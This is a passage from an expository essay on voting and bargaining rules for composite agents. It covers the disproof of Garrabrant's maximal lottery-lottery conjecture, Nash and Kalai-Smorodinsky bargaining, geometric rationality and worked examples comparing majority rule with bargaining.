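One obvious list is a grid of all the lotteries whose probabilities are multiples of 1/n, for a large whole number n. With three options, this gives 496 lotteries for n = 30 and 861 for n = 40. Garrabrant used a standard linear programming solver to compute the result for three voters with different utility functions. The final probabilities of the three options were 0.262, 0.415 and 0.323 on the coarser grid, and 0.263, 0.417 and 0.320 on the finer one. The lottery-lotteries themselves spread their probability over a large part of the triangle of possible lotteries, in an irregular pattern that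 Garrabrant suspected was a fractal.

Since the final probabilities hardly changed, Garrabrant guessed that the results converge to a maximal lottery-lottery over all lotteries as the grid gets finer. This was part of a more general conjecture that a maximal lottery-lottery exists for every finite set of options and every distribution of utility functions.

### Why the proof doesn't extend to all lotteries

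Games with infinitely many moves need not have an equilibrium. For example, if two players each name a whole number and the larger one wins, any strategy loses to one that names larger numbers. Unlike the set of whole numbers, the set of all lotteries is compact, which means roughly that it is bounded and includes its edges. With a compact set of moves, continuous payoffs would guarantee an equilibrium.

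The payoffs here jump at ties, so they are not continuous. Suppose a composite has only one subagent, which wants to work, and compares a lottery with a 50% chance of work to a second lottery. The second lottery wins the whole vote, with a margin of 1, whether its chance of work is 51% or 50.001%. At exactly 50% its margin drops to 0, and just below 50% it drops to −1. Auctions have similar jumps, since the smallest increase in a bid can decide who wins. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat searched the literature on such games but found nothing they could apply.

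In the comments on *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, one reader tried to construct a maximal lottery-lottery as the limit of a long sequence of lottery-lotteries, each chosen to do well against all the earlier ones. The reader withdrew the attempt after finding that a limit can do worse than everything leading up to it. Suppose one subagent cares only about work and another, with equal weight, cares only about exercise. Their composite faces a rival that picks sleep half the time and otherwise a random mix of work and exercise. A lottery with a 99.9% chance of work and a 0.1% chance of exercise gets about three quarters of the votes. It nearly always gets the vote of the subagent that wants work, and it gets the other's vote whenever the rival picks sleep. Reducing the chance of exercise further makes hardly any difference until it reaches zero. At zero, the subagent that wants exercise is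 indifferent between work and sleep, and the lottery's share falls to 5/8, counting a tie as half a vote.

### A group with no maximal lottery-lottery

The conjecture is false. Another reader posted a counterexample as a comment on Garrabrant's post, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. AI found most of the disproof, but a person had already written the definitions and theorem statement, so the proof addresses the question as originally posed.

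The counterexample has three options and four kinds of voter, with weights of 8, 8, 8 and 1. We can present them as the person's evening, with somewhat different utilities and an extra subagent called Fatigue:

| Subagent | Weight | Work | Exercise | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 8/25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort | 8/25 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Health | 8/25 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Fatigue | 1/25 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

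Ambition wants only to work, Comfort will accept anything except exercise, and Health most wants to exercise but prefers sleep to work. Fatigue wants only sleep.

The problem appears even on a small grid of lotteries. If all probabilities must be multiples of 1/2, there are six lotteries. Sleep for certain beats each of the other five by 1/25, so the composite goes to sleep. In each of these votes, the three large subagents cancel out and Fatigue decides.

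If probabilities must be multiples of 1/4, there are 15 lotteries, and sleep is no longer unbeaten. A lottery with a 1/4 chance of work, a 1/2 chance of exercise and a 1/4 chance of sleep beats it by 16 to 9. Ambition gains a chance of work, and Health's expected utility rises from 1/2 to 5/8. But an even mix of work and sleep beats this three-way lottery by 17 to 8, and sleep beats the even mix by 9 to 8, with Comfort indifferent. Solving this cycle like the earlier one gives a probability of 9/17 to sleep, 7/17 to the even mix and 1/17 to the three-way lottery. None of the other 12 lotteries beats this combination. The final probabilities are 75% sleep, about 22% work and about 3% exercise.

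That answer also fails when the probabilities can be multiples of 1/8. A lottery with a 3/8 chance of work and a 5/8 chance of sleep does as well as the even mix against the other two lotteries, and it beats the even mix by 9 to 8. It therefore beats the whole combination, by an average margin of 7/425, or about 1.6% of the total weight. Finer grids allow further small shifts like this, and the disproof shows that refining the grid never reaches a lottery-lottery that is unbeaten by all such shifts.

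### How the disproof works

The disproof uses a certificate that anyone can check. It lists five test rivals with whole-number weights that sum to 136. A lottery's score is the weighted sum of its vote margins against these rivals. If every possible lottery has a negative score, every lottery-lottery loses to at least one of the five.

Three of the tests use a rival shifted very slightly towards some other lottery. The shift is small enough to change only the votes of subagents who would otherwise be indifferent. This is how the certificate exploits the jumps at ties. Sleep for certain scores as follows:

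| Rival | Test weight | Votes for sleep | Votes for rival | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep for certain | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep, shifted towards 1/4 work, 1/2 exercise and 1/4 sleep | 4 | 9 | 16 | −28 |
| Even mix of work and sleep | 43 | 9 | 8 | +43 |
| Even mix of work and sleep, shifted towards sleep | 26 | 9 | 8 | +26 |
| Even mix of work and exercise, shifted towards 1/4 exercise and 3/4 sleep | 6 | 9 | 16 | −42 |

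The total is −1. Without the shift, Health would be indifferent in the last row, because sleep and an even mix of work and exercise are each worth 1/2 to it. The shift makes the rival slightly better for Health, which changes sleep's margin from +1 to −7.

We need to check only 45 of the infinitely many other lotteries. A subagent's vote in a test changes only when the lottery crosses a line where that subagent is indifferent between the lottery and the unshifted rival. Ambition is indifferent where the chance of work is 0 or 1/2, Comfort where the chance of exercise is 0 or 1/2, and Fatigue where the chance of sleep is 0, 1/2 or 1. Health is indifferent where work and exercise are equally likely, and where the chance of work exceeds the chance of exercise by 1/2. These lines divide the triangle of lotteries into a finite number of regions, line segments and points, and the score is constant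 within each piece. The 45 lotteries form a grid with steps of 1/8, which has at least one lottery in every piece. A grid with steps of 1/4 would miss some regions.

All 45 scores are negative. Sleep for certain and the even mix of work and sleep score highest, at −1 each, while work for certain scores −56 and exercise for certain scores −768. The scores are whole numbers because the votes and test weights are, so none can lie between −1 and 0.

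A lottery-lottery's score is the average of the scores of the lotteries in it, so it is also −1 or lower. Since the test weights sum to 136, the lottery-lottery must lose at least one test by at least 1/136 of a vote on average. There are 25 votes in total, so this is a majority margin of at least 1/(136 × 25) = 1/3,400. The shifts don't weaken this bound. If the lottery-lottery loses every test by exactly 1/3,400, then sleep for certain, an unshifted rival, already beats it by that margin. Otherwise it loses some test by more, and a rival with a small enough real shift still beats it by at least 1/3,400.

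### Approximately maximal lottery-lotteries

Before the disproof, another commenter on *Open Problem in Voting Theory* had suggested that even if no lottery-lottery is maximal, there might be one for any margin, however small, that no rival beats by more than that margin. The commenter proved this on the assumption that every lottery-lottery has a "stably good" response, meaning one that loses by at most a small margin even when the opponent changes slightly.

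The certificate rules out this hope too. For the four subagents above, every lottery-lottery has a worst loss of at least 1/3,400, however fine its probabilities. So the assumption about stably good responses must also be false.

The certificate gives only a lower limit on the loss: 1/3,400, or about 0.03% of the total weight. An agent might well tolerate a loss of that size, but the certificate doesn't show that any lottery-lottery keeps its losses that small, and other groups of subagents could have larger ones.

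The failure also doesn't depend on the exact weights of 8, 8, 8 and 1. The finitely many scores to check are all strictly negative, so they stay negative if the weights change by a small enough amount. The certificate is more sensitive to the utilities. It relies on exact indifference, such as Comfort's between work and sleep, and would need revising if Comfort had even a faint preference between them. The counterexample therefore doesn't show how common the problem is among subagents without such exact indifference. Many groups do have a maximal lottery-lottery, including the three would-be leaders and any group in which subagents with most of the weight share a favourite option.

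### Possible substitutes

The simplest substitute is a finite grid. Garrabrant pointed out that this makes the rule usable without a proof of the conjecture. A grid is also fairly realistic for a composite agent, since no physical system can distinguish probabilities that are arbitrarily close.

The drawback is that the choice of grid can affect the decision. The four subagents above sleep with certainty on the grid of halves but only 75% of the time on the grid of quarters, and their preferences give no reason to choose one grid over the other. A fixed grid also violates lottery independence. Suppose we add an even mix of work and exercise as a new option and still allow only even mixes of options. Mixing the new option with exercise gives a lottery with a 1/4 chance of work and a 3/4 chance of exercise, which beats sleep by 16 to 9. Sleep can then no longer be certain, even though the new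 option was already available as a lottery. Garrabrant's guess about the limit fails for this group too. No maximal lottery-lottery exists for it, so the results cannot converge to one as the grid gets finer, though they may still converge to something else.

One commenter proposed a weaker definition, under which a lottery-lottery is acceptable if no rival wins more than half of the votes outright, so ties favour the existing choice. The commenter sketched an existence proof, and Garrabrant thought the proof worked but the definition was too weak. Even if all the subagents have the same favourite option, the definition lets the composite choose it only half the time, because a rival that always chooses it wins outright only in the other half of cases.

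The commenter then suggested choosing the lottery-lottery that minimizes the largest share of outright votes any rival can win against it. This solves the problem of the unanimous favourite, since only choosing that favourite every time reduces the share to zero. Such a lottery-lottery always exists, because when lotteries approach a limit, a strict preference can become a tie but a tie cannot become a strict preference, so the largest share can only stay the same or fall. The repair is promising, but the commenter didn't check whether it keeps the lottery Condorcet criterion or lottery independence, which were the original reasons for wanting lottery-lotteries.

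Another proposal keeps the definition but replaces the subagents' four exact utility functions with a smooth distribution clustered around them. A small change in one lottery relative to another then changes only a few votes, so the margin no longer jumps except where the two lotteries coincide. The commenter who proposed this gave a rough argument that a maximal lottery-lottery then exists. The composite would calculate the final probabilities for distributions clustered more and more tightly around the original functions, and use the limit of those probabilities. If some option beats every other lottery, and still does when the utilities change slightly, this method chooses it with certainty.

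Blurring suits a mind better than an election because a ballot contains definite numbers, while a subagent's utilities are at best a summary of somewhat variable behaviour. Comfort's exact indifference between work and sleep, for example, is an idealization. A composite could also use a small, fixed amount of blur instead of taking the limit, which may not be unique because different sequences of blurred groups could lead to different final probabilities. The commenter suggested averaging over all the possible limits, but described these ideas as raw thoughts and had no full proof that the average would satisfy lottery independence.

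All of these substitutes are still forms of majority rule, unlike the variant that Lorxus proposed in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* (2024). According to a comment on it, that variant always has an outcome only because it redefines the rule as the Nash solution.

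## How does Nash bargaining decide, and what does geometric rationality add?

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the subagents' gains from agreeing. The subagents don't vote, so it avoids the ties that defeat maximal lottery-lotteries. Nash (1950) wrote *The Bargaining Problem* about pairs of negotiators, such as two trading nations or an employer and a labour union, but the same mathematics applies to parts of one agent.

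### The bargaining problem

Each lottery gives every subagent an expected utility, so we can plot the lottery as a point with one coordinate per subagent. These points form the feasible set. Because the composite can mix any two lotteries, the set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. If the list of options is finite, the set is also compact.

The disagreement point is the list of utilities the subagents get if bargaining fails. When a union's negotiations fail, the result might be a strike. The parts of a mind can't leave each other, but they can fail to reach a decision, as when Builder and Wrecker keep arguing and the child goes off to eat. Nash considered only problems in which some agreement would make everyone better off than if bargaining failed.

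In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack swap belongings without using money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, while Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Under the product rule, the best deal is that Bill gives Jack everything except the box and Jack gives Bill everything except the hat. Bill gives up items worth 8 to him and receives items worth 20, a gain of 12. Jack gives up 4 and receives 9, a gain of 5. The product of the gains is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4. Their sum would rise from 17 to 18, but their product would fall to 56. The product rule can therefore favor a more even division over a larger total. A deal that gives one side no gain has a product of zero.

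### Four axioms and a product

Nash didn't start from the product. He listed properties that a reasonable rule should have and showed that they leave only one rule. In the form that Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, gives them, the properties are roughly:

- Pareto optimality: the rule never picks an outcome if another feasible one is better for both sides.
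- Symmetry: if the feasible set looks the same from both sides, both gain equally.
- Scale invariance: changing the units of someone's utility function doesn't change the outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some outcomes become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the rule still picks it.

The proof for two subagents is short:

1. Choose the zero points and units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product is (1, 1). Scale invariance allows this.
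2. No feasible point now has coordinates that sum to more than 2. If one did, a small step from (1, 1) towards it would give a product above 1.
3. Enlarge the feasible set to a square that treats both subagents alike and has one side on the line where the utilities sum to 2. In this larger problem, symmetry and Pareto optimality leave only (1, 1).
4. Remove the outcomes added in step 3. The point (1, 1) is still feasible, so by the last axiom the rule must still pick it.

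Roth replaced Pareto optimality with the weaker-looking requirement that everyone gains something. Suppose a rule picked a wasteful point z although some point t was better. Shrinking each subagent's utilities until t lands on z gives a feasible set that lies inside the original and still contains z, so the rule must pick z again. But scale invariance requires it to pick the shrunken version of z, which is a different point. So a rule that satisfies the other axioms can't pick a wasteful point. This suits subagents, since it's easier to believe that each part of a mind insists on some gain than that the parts together never miss an opportunity.

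Symmetry is the axiom to drop when subagents have unequal influence. The remaining axioms then allow a family of rules, which maximize

(u₁ − d₁)^w₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^w₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^wₙ

where dᵢ is subagent i's utility at the disagreement point and wᵢ is its weight. Anbarci and Sun trace this weighted version to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten in 1972. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, interprets the exponents as bargaining power.

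The weighted product solves the cake problem that Ngo raised against weighted sums. Suppose Alice has weight w and gets a share x, the other subagent gets the rest, and both get nothing without an agreement. The composite then maximizes x^w × (1 − x)^(1 − w). Taking the logarithm and setting the derivative to zero gives w/x = (1 − w)/(1 − x), so Alice's share equals her weight (x = w). A lottery that gives her the whole cake with probability w, and otherwise gives it to the other subagent, has the same expected utilities as this division, so the rule ranks the two equally.

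A composite may not need an arbitrator to calculate the Nash solution, because two patient subagents could get close to it by haggling. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two people take turns proposing a division, which the other accepts or refuses, and each delay makes the eventual deal worth less. If the deal loses 10% of its value to each of them per round, the first proposer gets about 53% of a cake, and the other accepts at once. As the loss from delay shrinks, the division approaches the Nash solution, which here is an even split.

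### Why there is always a solution

The weighted product is a continuous function of the utilities, and the feasible points at which nobody falls below the disagreement point form a compact set. A continuous function on a compact set always reaches a maximum, so some point in this set maximizes the product. The maximum is positive because at least one feasible point gives everyone a gain.

If all the weights are positive, the best point is also unique. Maximizing the product is the same as maximizing its logarithm, which is the weighted sum of the logarithms of the gains. The logarithm is strictly concave, meaning that its value halfway between two different numbers is higher than the average of its values at those numbers. If two different points both had the largest product, the point halfway between them would be feasible, because the set is convex, and its weighted sum of logarithms would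 be higher than theirs, which is a contradiction. So only one set of expected utilities for the subagents maximizes the product, though several lotteries may produce it, as with dividing the cake and drawing lots for it.

Maximal lottery-lotteries fail at the first step of this argument because a subagent's vote jumps when it stops being indifferent between two options. If the four subagents from the counterexample each get utility 0 when they fail to agree, the Nash solution is to work with probability 51.5%, exercise with 15.5% and sleep with 33%. If Comfort began to like sleep very slightly more than work, these probabilities would move very slightly, but in a vote between the two, Comfort would cast its full vote for sleep. Nash wrote at the outset that what each player can expect should depend continuously on the numbers that describe the game.

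The product also keeps a settlement among more than two subagents stable when only some of them renegotiate. If the composite fixes what the others get at the solution, those renegotiating return to the same point, because the fixed subagents only contribute a constant factor to the product. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds this property very appealing and reports that Terje Lensberg proved in 1988 that it can replace independence of irrelevant alternatives in Nash's theorem.

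### The Kalai-Smorodinsky alternative

Critics attack the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives most. The usual complaint, as *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives* (2025) describes it, is that the axiom requires the same choice even when removing outcomes has shifted the balance between the parties. Suppose Alice and Bob have equal weight and Bob can't eat more than half the cake. The even split is still feasible, so the Nash solution doesn't change. But one could argue that Alice's position has improved, since she can still hope for the whole cake and Bob can't.

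In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky argued from axioms for a rule that takes such hopes into account. The rule finds the most each subagent could gain without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. With two subagents, it then picks the point on the Pareto frontier where each gets the same fraction of its own maximum. With more than two, it raises the smallest fraction as far as possible. In the cake example, Alice's maximum is now twice Bob's, so she gets two thirds and he gets one third.

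The rule keeps Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but drops independence of irrelevant alternatives. In its place it has individual monotonicity, which requires that adding new outcomes never hurts a subagent as long as the others' best possible gains stay the same. The Nash solution violates this. Suppose Ambition and Health have equal weight and get nothing if they disagree:

| Option | Ambition | Health |
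|---|---|---|
| Working at a desk | 1 | 0 |
| Going for a run | 0 | 1 |
| Taking a work call on a walk | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Working on an exercise bike | 1 | 0.7 |

Before the person owns an exercise bike, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both choose the walk. With the bike, the Nash solution is to use it every time, since 1 × 0.7 is more than 0.75 × 0.75 and no mixture of the bike and a run does better. The purchase therefore lowers Health from 0.75 to 0.7, even though it made it possible for both subagents to gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would choose a run about 23% of the time and the bike otherwise, which gives each subagent 0.77.

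The two rules also treat risk aversion differently. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country that wants to join negotiate a tariff rate t between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − t, and the country, which is risk-averse, has utility equal to the square root of t. The Nash solution is a tariff of 1/3, which gives the Union 0.67 and the country 0.58. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the tariff is 0.38 and each side gets 0.62. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the Nash solution responds more strongly to one party's advantage. It also cites some experimental evidence that people prefer an outcome closer to the Kalai-Smorodinsky one.

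Kalai-Smorodinsky has a drawback for subagents, though, which Treutlein points out. Suppose three players can share one unit of extra utility, and two of them have the same utility function, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives the pair's goal half of the surplus, as if there were only one of them. The symmetric Nash solution maximizes x × x × (1 − x), where x is the share for the pair's goal, and gives it two thirds. Treutlein thinks two players should count for more than one. To treat duplicates as one subagent instead, a composite can give each half the weight, and the weighted Nash solution then splits the surplus evenly between the two goals. The standard Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has no weights to adjust, so it seems less suitable for an agent whose parts differ in influence, even though it handles new options better.

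### From a product to a geometric mean

The weighted product is a geometric expectation, which raises each number to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With equal weights, the geometric expectation of 4 and 9 is 6, while their ordinary average is 6.5. If any number with a positive weight is zero, the geometric expectation is zero too.

Garrabrant (2022), in *Geometric Rationality*, uses the term for a group of techniques that tend to maximize such expectations. For choices between lotteries there is an exact definition. The composite prefers whichever lottery p has the higher value of

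G(p) = u₁(p)^w₁ × u₂(p)^w₂ × … × uₙ(p)^wₙ

where uᵢ(p) is subagent i's ordinary expected utility and utilities are never negative. There are two averages here. Inside, each subagent takes an arithmetic mean over what might happen in the world. Outside, the composite takes a geometric mean over its subagents. If we put 0 in place of every dᵢ in the Nash product, we get exactly this formula, so the composite's favourite lottery is the Nash solution with the disagreement point at utility 0.

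One reader asked why the geometric mean isn't used for everything. If it were, the composite could never draw lots, even for things that it can't divide. Suppose Alice and Bob toss a coin for the cake. Each has an expected utility of 1/2, so the composite values the toss as much as an even split. If it also took a geometric mean over the coin's outcomes, the toss would have a value of zero, because each of them gets nothing on one side of the coin.

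Another reader complained that this is Nash bargaining under a new name, which might mislead people into thinking that it competes with ordinary theories of rationality. The complaint is partly right, because the optimum is the same. But Nash's rule only selects an option from a feasible set, whereas Garrabrant's definition ranks every lottery against every other. That makes it a proposal about what a composite agent prefers, so those preferences can be checked against axioms. They violate independence, as Garrabrant accepts. An agent with a single utility function is the special case in which one subagent has all the weight.

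Garrabrant also hopes that it won't matter where one draws the boundaries between groups of subagents. Under majority rule it matters a lot, because a faction that votes internally and then acts as a bloc can swing a decision that its members would have lost voting individually. With a geometric mean, combining the members of each faction and then combining the factions by their total weights gives the same product as combining all the subagents at once.

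*Unpacking Geometric Rationality*, a step-by-step restatement from December 2025, finds a limit to this. If two factions bargain as units, each compares a deal with what it could achieve alone. They then maximize (A − a) × (B − b), where A and B are the factions' geometric means under the deal, and a and b are what those means would be without it. This matches the product over all members only if a and b are zero, so the boundaries between factions matter unless everyone measures gains from the same zero point.

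Multiplying utilities can also rank lotteries wrongly when some utilities are negative. A lottery that leaves two subagents at −2 and −3 scores +6, while one that gives both of them +2 scores only +4. Before multiplying, the composite therefore has to reject any lottery that takes a subagent below zero. Garrabrant's definition does this by assuming that utilities are never negative, which *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* finds unsatisfying for agents that act over time and can lose what they have. The choice of zero point also affects which lottery wins, so it needs a justification.

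### The view from behind the veil

Garrabrant defends the rule by imagining someone who must choose for a whole group from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member they will turn out to be. For a composite agent, a subagent's weight serves as the probability of turning out to be that subagent.

A utilitarian behind the veil maximizes the weighted average of everyone's expected utility, and an egalitarian maximizes the expected utility of whoever is worst off. Both need a common scale for utilities, and a wrong scale can give absurd results. Garrabrant illustrates this with characters from *Sesame Street*. If Cookie Monster gets enormous utility from each cookie, a utilitarian will spend nearly everything on cookies. If Oscar the Grouch hates everything, so his utility never exceeds a tiny fraction, an egalitarian will spend nearly everything on Oscar. The Nash solution avoids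 both problems because multiplying one member's utilities by a positive constant multiplies every lottery's product by the same constant, which doesn't change which lottery has the highest product.

Garrabrant then shows that, given the weights and zero points, one can always choose scales on which the utilitarian and the egalitarian agree, and that what they agree on is the Nash solution:

1. Find the lottery A with the highest geometric expectation, and divide each member's utility function by what that member gets from A. Everyone now gets exactly 1 from A.
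2. Suppose some lottery B had a weighted average of 1 + ε, with ε above zero. Mix a small probability of B into A. The weighted average of utilities then rises at rate ε.
3. Close to 1, the logarithm of a number grows as fast as the number itself. So the weighted average of logarithms would start to rise at rate ε too, and the mixture would have a higher geometric expectation than A. That contradicts step 1, so no lottery has a weighted average above 1, and A is a best choice for the utilitarian.
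4. A lottery that gave everyone more than 1 would have a weighted average above 1, which step 3 has ruled out. So A is also a best choice for the egalitarian.

If Alice has a weight of 0.6 in the cake example, A gives her 60% of the cake. When her share is x, her rescaled utility is x/0.6 and Bob's is (1 − x)/0.4. The weighted average of these is 1 for every division, so the utilitarian is indifferent, as Ngo complained. The egalitarian wants the two utilities to be equal, which happens only at x = 0.6.

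The link between the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules predates Garrabrant's argument. Matveenko, in *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights*, credits it to the economist Lloyd Shapley in 1969. The link is limited as a reason to use Nash bargaining, because the scales that make the utilitarian and egalitarian rules agree come from the Nash solution. Someone with independent grounds for a different scale has no reason to adopt them. But such grounds rarely exist for the parts of a mind, and without them Nash bargaining has an advantage over the other two rules because it doesn't need a common scale.

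### Kelly betting

Garrabrant applies the same idea to gambling. Suppose you have 100 dollars and can bet any amount at even odds on a coin that you think has a 60% chance of landing heads. To maximize your expected wealth, you should bet everything on heads. Kelly betting maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead, so you would bet only 20 dollars.

In Garrabrant's version, the future self who will see heads owns 60 of the dollars and the future self who will see tails owns the other 40. Each bets its money on its own side of the coin. The bets partly cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. If the bookmaker takes a cut, both selves lose by betting against each other, and they can use Nash bargaining to share what they save by cancelling the overlapping bets.

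Kelly betting takes the geometric mean over possible states of the world, weighted by their probabilities, while a composite agent takes it over subagents. As a result, a Kelly bettor can be an ordinary expected-utility maximizer whose utility function is the logarithm of wealth, but a composite that takes an arithmetic mean over states of the world and a geometric mean over several subagents generally can't be an expected-utility maximizer.

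*Unpacking Geometric Rationality* also derives Thompson sampling this way. An agent using Thompson sampling doesn't know which of several actions is best, so it takes each one with a probability equal to its chance of being the best. In the derivation, each action has a subagent that wants only that action taken, and the subagent's weight is the action's chance of being the best. Nash bargaining then divides the probability between the actions in proportion to these weights, as it divides the cake.

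But an agent that bargains over everything may never pursue any goal very hard. Garrabrant warns that if the clusters that maximize ordinary expected utility are too small, the agent spreads its actions over many goals without maximizing any. The definition doesn't determine how large the clusters should be.

### Saving the world or playing video games

Garrabrant gives the example of a person who is 2/3 in favour of saving the world and 1/3 in favour of playing video games. In any one situation, the person maximizes p^(2/3) × (1 − p)^(1/3), where p is the share of time spent on saving the world, which gives p = 2/3.

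Then the world-saving part has an idea. The person doesn't know in advance how much influence they will have, so why not work only where the work counts most? Suppose there are five equally likely kinds of world, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of work in world i is i times as likely to save the world as an hour in world 1. Let pᵢ be the share of time spent working in world i. Leaving out constant factors, which don't affect the Nash solution, the two subagents have these utilities:

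- Saving the world: S = p₁ + 2p₂ + 3p₃ + 4p₄ + 5p₅
- Playing games: V = 5 − p₁ − p₂ − p₃ − p₄ − p₅

The product S^(2/3) × V^(1/3) is largest when the person always works in worlds 3, 4 and 5 and always plays in worlds 1 and 2. The derivative of the product's logarithm with respect to pᵢ is 2i/(3S) − 1/(3V), which equals (i − 3)/18 under this plan because S = 12 and V = 2. It is negative in worlds 1 and 2, where the person already does no work, and positive in worlds 4 and 5, where the person already works all the time, so any possible change in those worlds would lower the product. In world 3 the derivative is zero. Because the logarithm of the product is concave, no other plan can do better.

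Both subagents prefer this plan to working 2/3 of the time in every world, which gives S = 10 and V = 1.67. They both gain because the gaming subagent gives up its time where work is most useful in exchange for more time elsewhere.

Garrabrant, however, thinks this plan exploits the gaming part. Someone who wants to save the world may care equally about all five worlds, but the desire to play a game is usually about the world one is in. In world 5 the gaming part gets nothing, and it doesn't benefit from another version of the person playing in world 1. So Garrabrant replaces the single gaming subagent with five, one for each world, each with weight 1/15 and utility 1 − pᵢ.

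Setting the new derivatives to zero gives 1 − pᵢ = S/(10i). Substituting this into the formula for S gives S = 15 − S/2, so S = 10 and pᵢ = (i − 1)/i. The plans compare as follows:

| Plan | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 | S | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain within each world | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 10 | 1.67 |
| One gaming subagent | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 12 | 2 |
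| Five gaming subagents | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% | 80% | 10 | 2.28 |

Here V is the total playing time, regardless of who enjoys it. With five gaming subagents, the world-saving part does no better than if the person had worked 2/3 of the time in every world, and all of the gain from trading between worlds goes to games. The total weights are the same as before, and only what the gaming part cares about has changed. The Nash solution can therefore depend heavily on whether one describes a desire as one subagent or several.

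A reader noted that someone who bargains between moral theories faces the same choice. They can settle all decisions in one large bargain, which allows more trades but is hardly practical, or settle each decision separately and miss those trades.

### Does the geometric mean rescue lottery-lotteries?

Lorxus wanted to keep lottery-lotteries while protecting minorities from the majority, so Lorxus replaced the majority vote with a comparison of geometric means. One lottery-lottery beats another if it gives the voters a higher geometric mean of expected utility. Lorxus claimed in a 2024 post that "geometrically" maximal lottery-lotteries exist.

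Existence is then easy to prove. For any finite group of voters, the geometric mean is a continuous function on the set of lottery-lotteries, and that set is compact, so some lottery-lottery has the highest value. The same argument proves that the Nash solution exists. The upper level of chance also becomes unnecessary. A voter's expected utility depends only on the final probability of each option, so a single lottery with the same final probabilities can replace any lottery-lottery. A reader suspected this and asked whether the two levels still added anything.

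Garrabrant replied that the new rule was the Nash solution. Garrabrant likes Nash bargaining and dislikes majority rule, but had intended lottery-lotteries as the best possible version of majority rule. Any such version should choose an option that a majority of voters like best, but the Nash solution may not. Lorxus agreed that the post didn't prove the original conjecture. Lorxus's sequel, *Maximal Lottery-Lotteries*, describes three ways to construct the new kind of lottery-lottery, all of which turn out to be the Nash solution. It also notes that the result isn't unique, as expected if many lottery-lotteries have the same final probabilities.

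An electorate that Lorxus used to argue against majority voting makes the difference plain:

| Share of voters | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 48% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 1% | 0 | 0.55 | 1 |

A majority likes A best, so a maximal lottery-lottery chooses A every time, and the other 49% get nothing. Lorxus points out that B has a geometric mean of about 0.08, compared with zero for A. With the disagreement point at zero, the Nash solution is a lottery that does much better than either. It chooses A with probability 51%, which is the majority's share of the vote, and C with probability 49%, for a geometric mean of about 0.39.

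## When do majority rule and bargaining choose different outcomes?

If every subagent likes the same option best, the maximal lottery, the Nash solution and the weighted sum all choose it. The maximal lottery and the Nash solution can also agree when the subagents' preferences conflict symmetrically. In the evening cycle of work, exercise and sleep, suppose the three subagents have equal weight, and each gets utility 1 from its first choice, 0 from its third and the same amount between 0 and 1 from its second. The maximal lottery and the Nash solution then both give each activity a probability of 1/3, while the weighted sum ranks all lotteries equally.

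This agreement is easy to break. Suppose Comfort values work at 0.9, almost as much as sleep, while the other two subagents get almost nothing from their second choices. The Nash solution changes to about 2/3 work and 1/3 exercise, because work now satisfies two subagents. The maximal lottery stays at 1/3 for each option, because nobody's ranking has changed.

The table compares the rules in small decisions. Each subagent values its favourite option at 1 and any option without a stated value at 0. The disagreement point is 0 unless the table gives another.

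| Decision | Maximal lottery | Nash solution | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed subagents, 51% and 49% | First's favourite | 51% first's favourite, 49% second's | First's favourite |
| The same, 49% and 51% | Second's favourite | 49% first's favourite, 51% second's | Second's favourite |
| 60% and 40%, with a compromise worth 0.7 to each | Majority's favourite | Compromise | Compromise |
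| The same, but the minority gets 0.6 if bargaining fails | Majority's favourite | 80% compromise, 20% minority's favourite | Compromise |
| 40%, 30% and 30%, with a compromise worth 0.9 to the first two | First's favourite | 70% compromise, 30% third's favourite | Compromise |
| Three would-be leaders, with anarchy worth 0.2 to each | Anarchy | Each leader 1/3 | Any lottery over leaders |
| The evening with weights 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12, second choices worth almost nothing | 1/6 work, 1/3 exercise, 1/2 sleep | About 1/3 work, 1/4 exercise, 5/12 sleep | Sleep |
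| Everyone has the same favourite | That favourite | That favourite | That favourite |
| Symmetric three-way cycle | 1/3 each | 1/3 each | Any lottery |

### What a minority gets

When two opposed subagents have weights of 51% and 49%, the maximal lottery always chooses the first subagent's favourite. The Nash solution gives each subagent a chance of getting its favourite equal to its weight, as it does with the cake. If the weights swap, the first subagent's chance falls from 100% to zero under the maximal lottery or the weighted sum, but only from 51% to 49% under the Nash solution.

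A jump can also happen when the maximal lottery was already randomizing. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two groups of voters. In both groups, option 1 beats option 2 and option 2 beats option 3. Option 1 also beats option 3 in the first group, but loses to it in the second, which creates a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If the first group has 49% of the weight, the combined margins still form a cycle, and the maximal lottery gives options 1 and 3 about 49.5% probability each. At 51%, option 1 becomes the Condorcet winner and gets all the probability.

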